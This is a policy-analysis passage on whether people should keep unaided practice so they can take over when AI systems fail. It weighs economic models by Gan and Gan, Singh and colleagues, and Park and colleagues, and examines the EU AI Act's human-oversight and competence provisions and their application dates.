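Reserving decisions for people harms someone whenever the machine would have decided better. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a practised person in 3 percent. Reserving 2,400 decisions per period would then cause 48 extra mistakes, or 12 if simulators replaced three quarters of the live practice.

The benefit comes when the machine fails. Suppose it is out of action for one whole period, people must make all 40,000 decisions, and those without practice would get 10 percent wrong. Practice would prevent 2,800 mistakes. It prevents as many mistakes as it causes if such a failure happens about once in 58 periods, or once in 15 years if a period is three months. If the failure is rarer, or the decisions can wait, practice causes more mistakes than it prevents.

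Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, the people who receive the worse decisions may not be those who benefit later. An employer could have people decide only the cases where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, but this may give them little practice for serious cases. A second person or the machine could check each decision before anyone acts on it. This would prevent some of the harm, though people who expect a check may be less careful.

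Another objection is that people can take part without practising anything. An official who approves the machine's answer in 2,400 decisions may not have judged any of them. Rules that count cases also encourage employers to choose easy ones. A military surgeon can earn a year's points from appendix removals, and a reactor operator can complete the required shifts without changing the reactor's power. A participation rule needs to specify what people must do unaided, and someone has to test whether it keeps them competent.

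Simulators may also become outdated if nobody does the real task. The machine's records show how the world responds to the machine's choices, but the world may respond differently after a person takes over. For physical equipment, engineers can often get the missing data from tests, as reactor companies do when they compare a simulator with the plant. Getting that data is harder for work such as detecting fraud, because criminals change their methods in response to the machine.

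Checking a simulator against real work requires people to handle some live cases, but perhaps not many. An employer needs at most about 100 cases to estimate its staff's error rate on real cases to within 10 percentage points, whether it has 20 staff or 2,000. Keeping all the staff in practice through live work would take far more cases.

### What employers would choose for themselves

Two recent economic models suggest that, without a rule, employers might not maintain enough skill, even though they suffer when a machine fails and nobody can take over its work. Neither model uses data from real companies.

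Gan and Gan treat the evidence for spotting an error as the sum of what anyone can see, what trained skill adds and what the automated checker adds. If people are allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(√*E* − 1.645), where *E* is the total evidence and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value.

In one of the paper's examples, trained skill contributes 2.46 units of evidence, and what anyone could see contributes 0.25. The paper's formula gives the effect of adding one more unit of skill.

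| Evidence from the checker | Errors caught | Errors caught with one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0, checker not working | 50% | 61% |
| 2.25 | 72% | 79% |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Extra skill adds 11 percentage points when the checker is not working but only 0.1 when people have the best checker, so organisations in the model keep less skill as the checker improves. In the simulation, the organisation with the weakest checker keeps all of its routine work as practice, the one with the middle checker keeps 31 percent, and the one with the best keeps none.

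Relying on a strong checker can be a sensible choice. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. But during the failures, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. Much of this gap closes once people start practising again. After ten periods without a working checker, the organisation that had the best one misses 28.5 percent of errors, compared with 22.2 percent for the other.

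Liability for mistakes would help, but might not be enough. An organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors keeps so little skill that its people catch 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails. If it bore all the harm, they would catch 50 percent. That would still fall short of a rule requiring 60 percent, because the organisation chooses its level of skill to minimise its average costs.

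In the same model, the standard set by a competence rule can determine whether people must take part in the work. Training and practice both build skill, and the first hours of training are cheap. With the costs that Gan and Gan chose, training alone is the cheapest way for people to keep enough skill to catch about 36 percent of errors without the checker. To catch 50 percent, the cheapest combination of training and practice has people do 31 percent of the routine work. To catch 90 percent, they would do all of the routine work and train as well.

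These percentages depend on the costs assumed, and the model assumes that training and practice build the same skill. But they show that a competence rule can lead to participation even when training could also maintain the skill, because further training costs more. A requirement to catch at least 50 percent of errors during any failure would raise total costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. The other two would pay nothing extra, since they already keep enough skill.

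*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how a company chooses which employees get practice. In the model, the AI does better work than the employee when it functions, but it sometimes fails. Involving the employee lowers output now but builds skill for later. If employees cannot leave, the company involves its least skilled employees most, because they have the most to learn and the company may need them when the AI fails.

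Employees who can move to another company prefer jobs that build valuable skills. Companies that cannot compete on pay may then offer more practice to their better workers, for whom added skill is worth most in the labour market. The most practice may therefore go to the people a company wants to attract rather than those whose skills most need improving. A regulator that checked only the average amount of practice would not notice this.

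Worker mobility can also discourage companies from providing practice at all, since a rival may hire the worker they have paid to keep skilled. Singh and colleagues find that this happens when workers give little weight to how much skill a job builds. Even if two companies are identical, one can end up building skill while the other draws on the shared pool of workers. This is an argument for applying a practice requirement to a whole industry, so that a company that pays for practice is not at a disadvantage.

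In this model, the effect of better AI depends on whether it becomes more reliable or more capable. A more reliable AI fails less often, so the company has less need for a human backup. But people learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so the company may involve them most when reliability is moderate. A more capable AI that fails just as often does not reduce the need for backup, and it can lead the company to offer more practice when workers are mobile.

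### The EU AI Act as a competence rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Two of its provisions concern the people who oversee these systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it.

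Neither article explicitly requires overseers to be able to do the task themselves. Pressing a stop button takes little skill, but overriding a single decision can take a great deal, because an overseer who rejects the machine's assessment of a borrower needs some basis for a better one.

The articles set no minimum amount of practice and require no regular tests to keep overseers competent. Article 26 requires overseers to "have" the necessary competence, which suggests that an organisation breaks the rule if it keeps someone in the role after their skill has faded. But without a test, the organisation and the regulator may not find out. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often assume that an organisational chart is enough to show they have competent overseers.

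Suppliers could fill part of this gap. Article 14 lets them specify oversight measures for the user to carry out, and Article 26 requires users to follow the system's instructions. A supplier could therefore instruct hospitals to have doctors work without the AI on certain days. Suppliers have little commercial reason to do this, because the requirement would make their product more expensive to use.

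In one case, the Act does require people to take part. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Article 14 does not require the checkers to reach a view before seeing the system's answer, so the rule ensures that they take part but not that they practise making identifications unaided.

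These provisions do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which include many medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems intended for public authorities.

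Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never have to meet the competence requirement for it.

The amendments also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Under the new text, organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

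The European Commission can still explain what staying competent involves, because the amended Act provides for guidelines on both articles. Technical standards could also help. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

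### Proposals for required unaided practice

Some institutions already restrict when people may use AI. Singh and colleagues list several methods, including AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access, and a requirement to record a judgement before consulting the AI. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to define a problem themselves before using AI on it. These methods could help people learn a skill, but only some would keep experienced staff in practice. Someone who completes 100 unaided cases and then always uses AI may lose the skill.

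Gan and Gan propose applying three parts of the rules for reactor operators to people who check work alongside automated tools. Checkers would do a minimum amount of unaided work, take regular tests without the tool, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on the share of errors they must be able to catch, rather than being a fixed number of hours. If tests showed that training alone was enough, the organisation could reduce the unaided work.

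Such tests would have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound pieces of work would measure their example organisation's skill with a standard error of about 0.8 units. Without practice or training, the organisation would lose only 0.37 units of skill in one period, so a single test could easily miss the decline. The organisation would have to combine results from several people or wait longer between tests.

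Park and colleagues propose more specifically that people do 20 percent of tasks without AI. They simulated 100 people who learn by practising, forget when they delegate to AI, and delegate more as it outperforms them.

| Tasks reserved for unaided practice | Ability that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that reserving 20 percent of tasks leaves people with 92 percent more ability than reserving none. But their ability is still only 0.305, less than a third of full ability, so on these figures the proposal would not keep people competent by most standards. Only the 40 percent requirement leaves them with more than half.

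The results also depend heavily on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. In the model's basic equation, someone who permanently delegates 80 percent of tasks ends up with an ability of roughly 1 − 4*β*/*α*, where *β* is the rate of forgetting and *α* the rate of learning. That person keeps about 0.6 of full ability if *β* is a tenth of *α*, but only about 0.2 if it is a fifth.

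The evidence behind these rates is thin. For aviation, Park and colleagues treated a 38 percent failure rate on certain simulator tasks as a 38 percent loss of ability, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. For endoscopy, they attributed the whole fall in the Polish study to lost skill, although changes in the patients might explain it. The model also predicts that ability collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level, which Park and colleagues describe as an untested hypothesis.

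A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the requirement. Twenty percent would give the 200 people with 40,000 decisions 40 unaided cases each, more than three times the 12 they need. It would give the 20 people with ten decisions only two cases to share.
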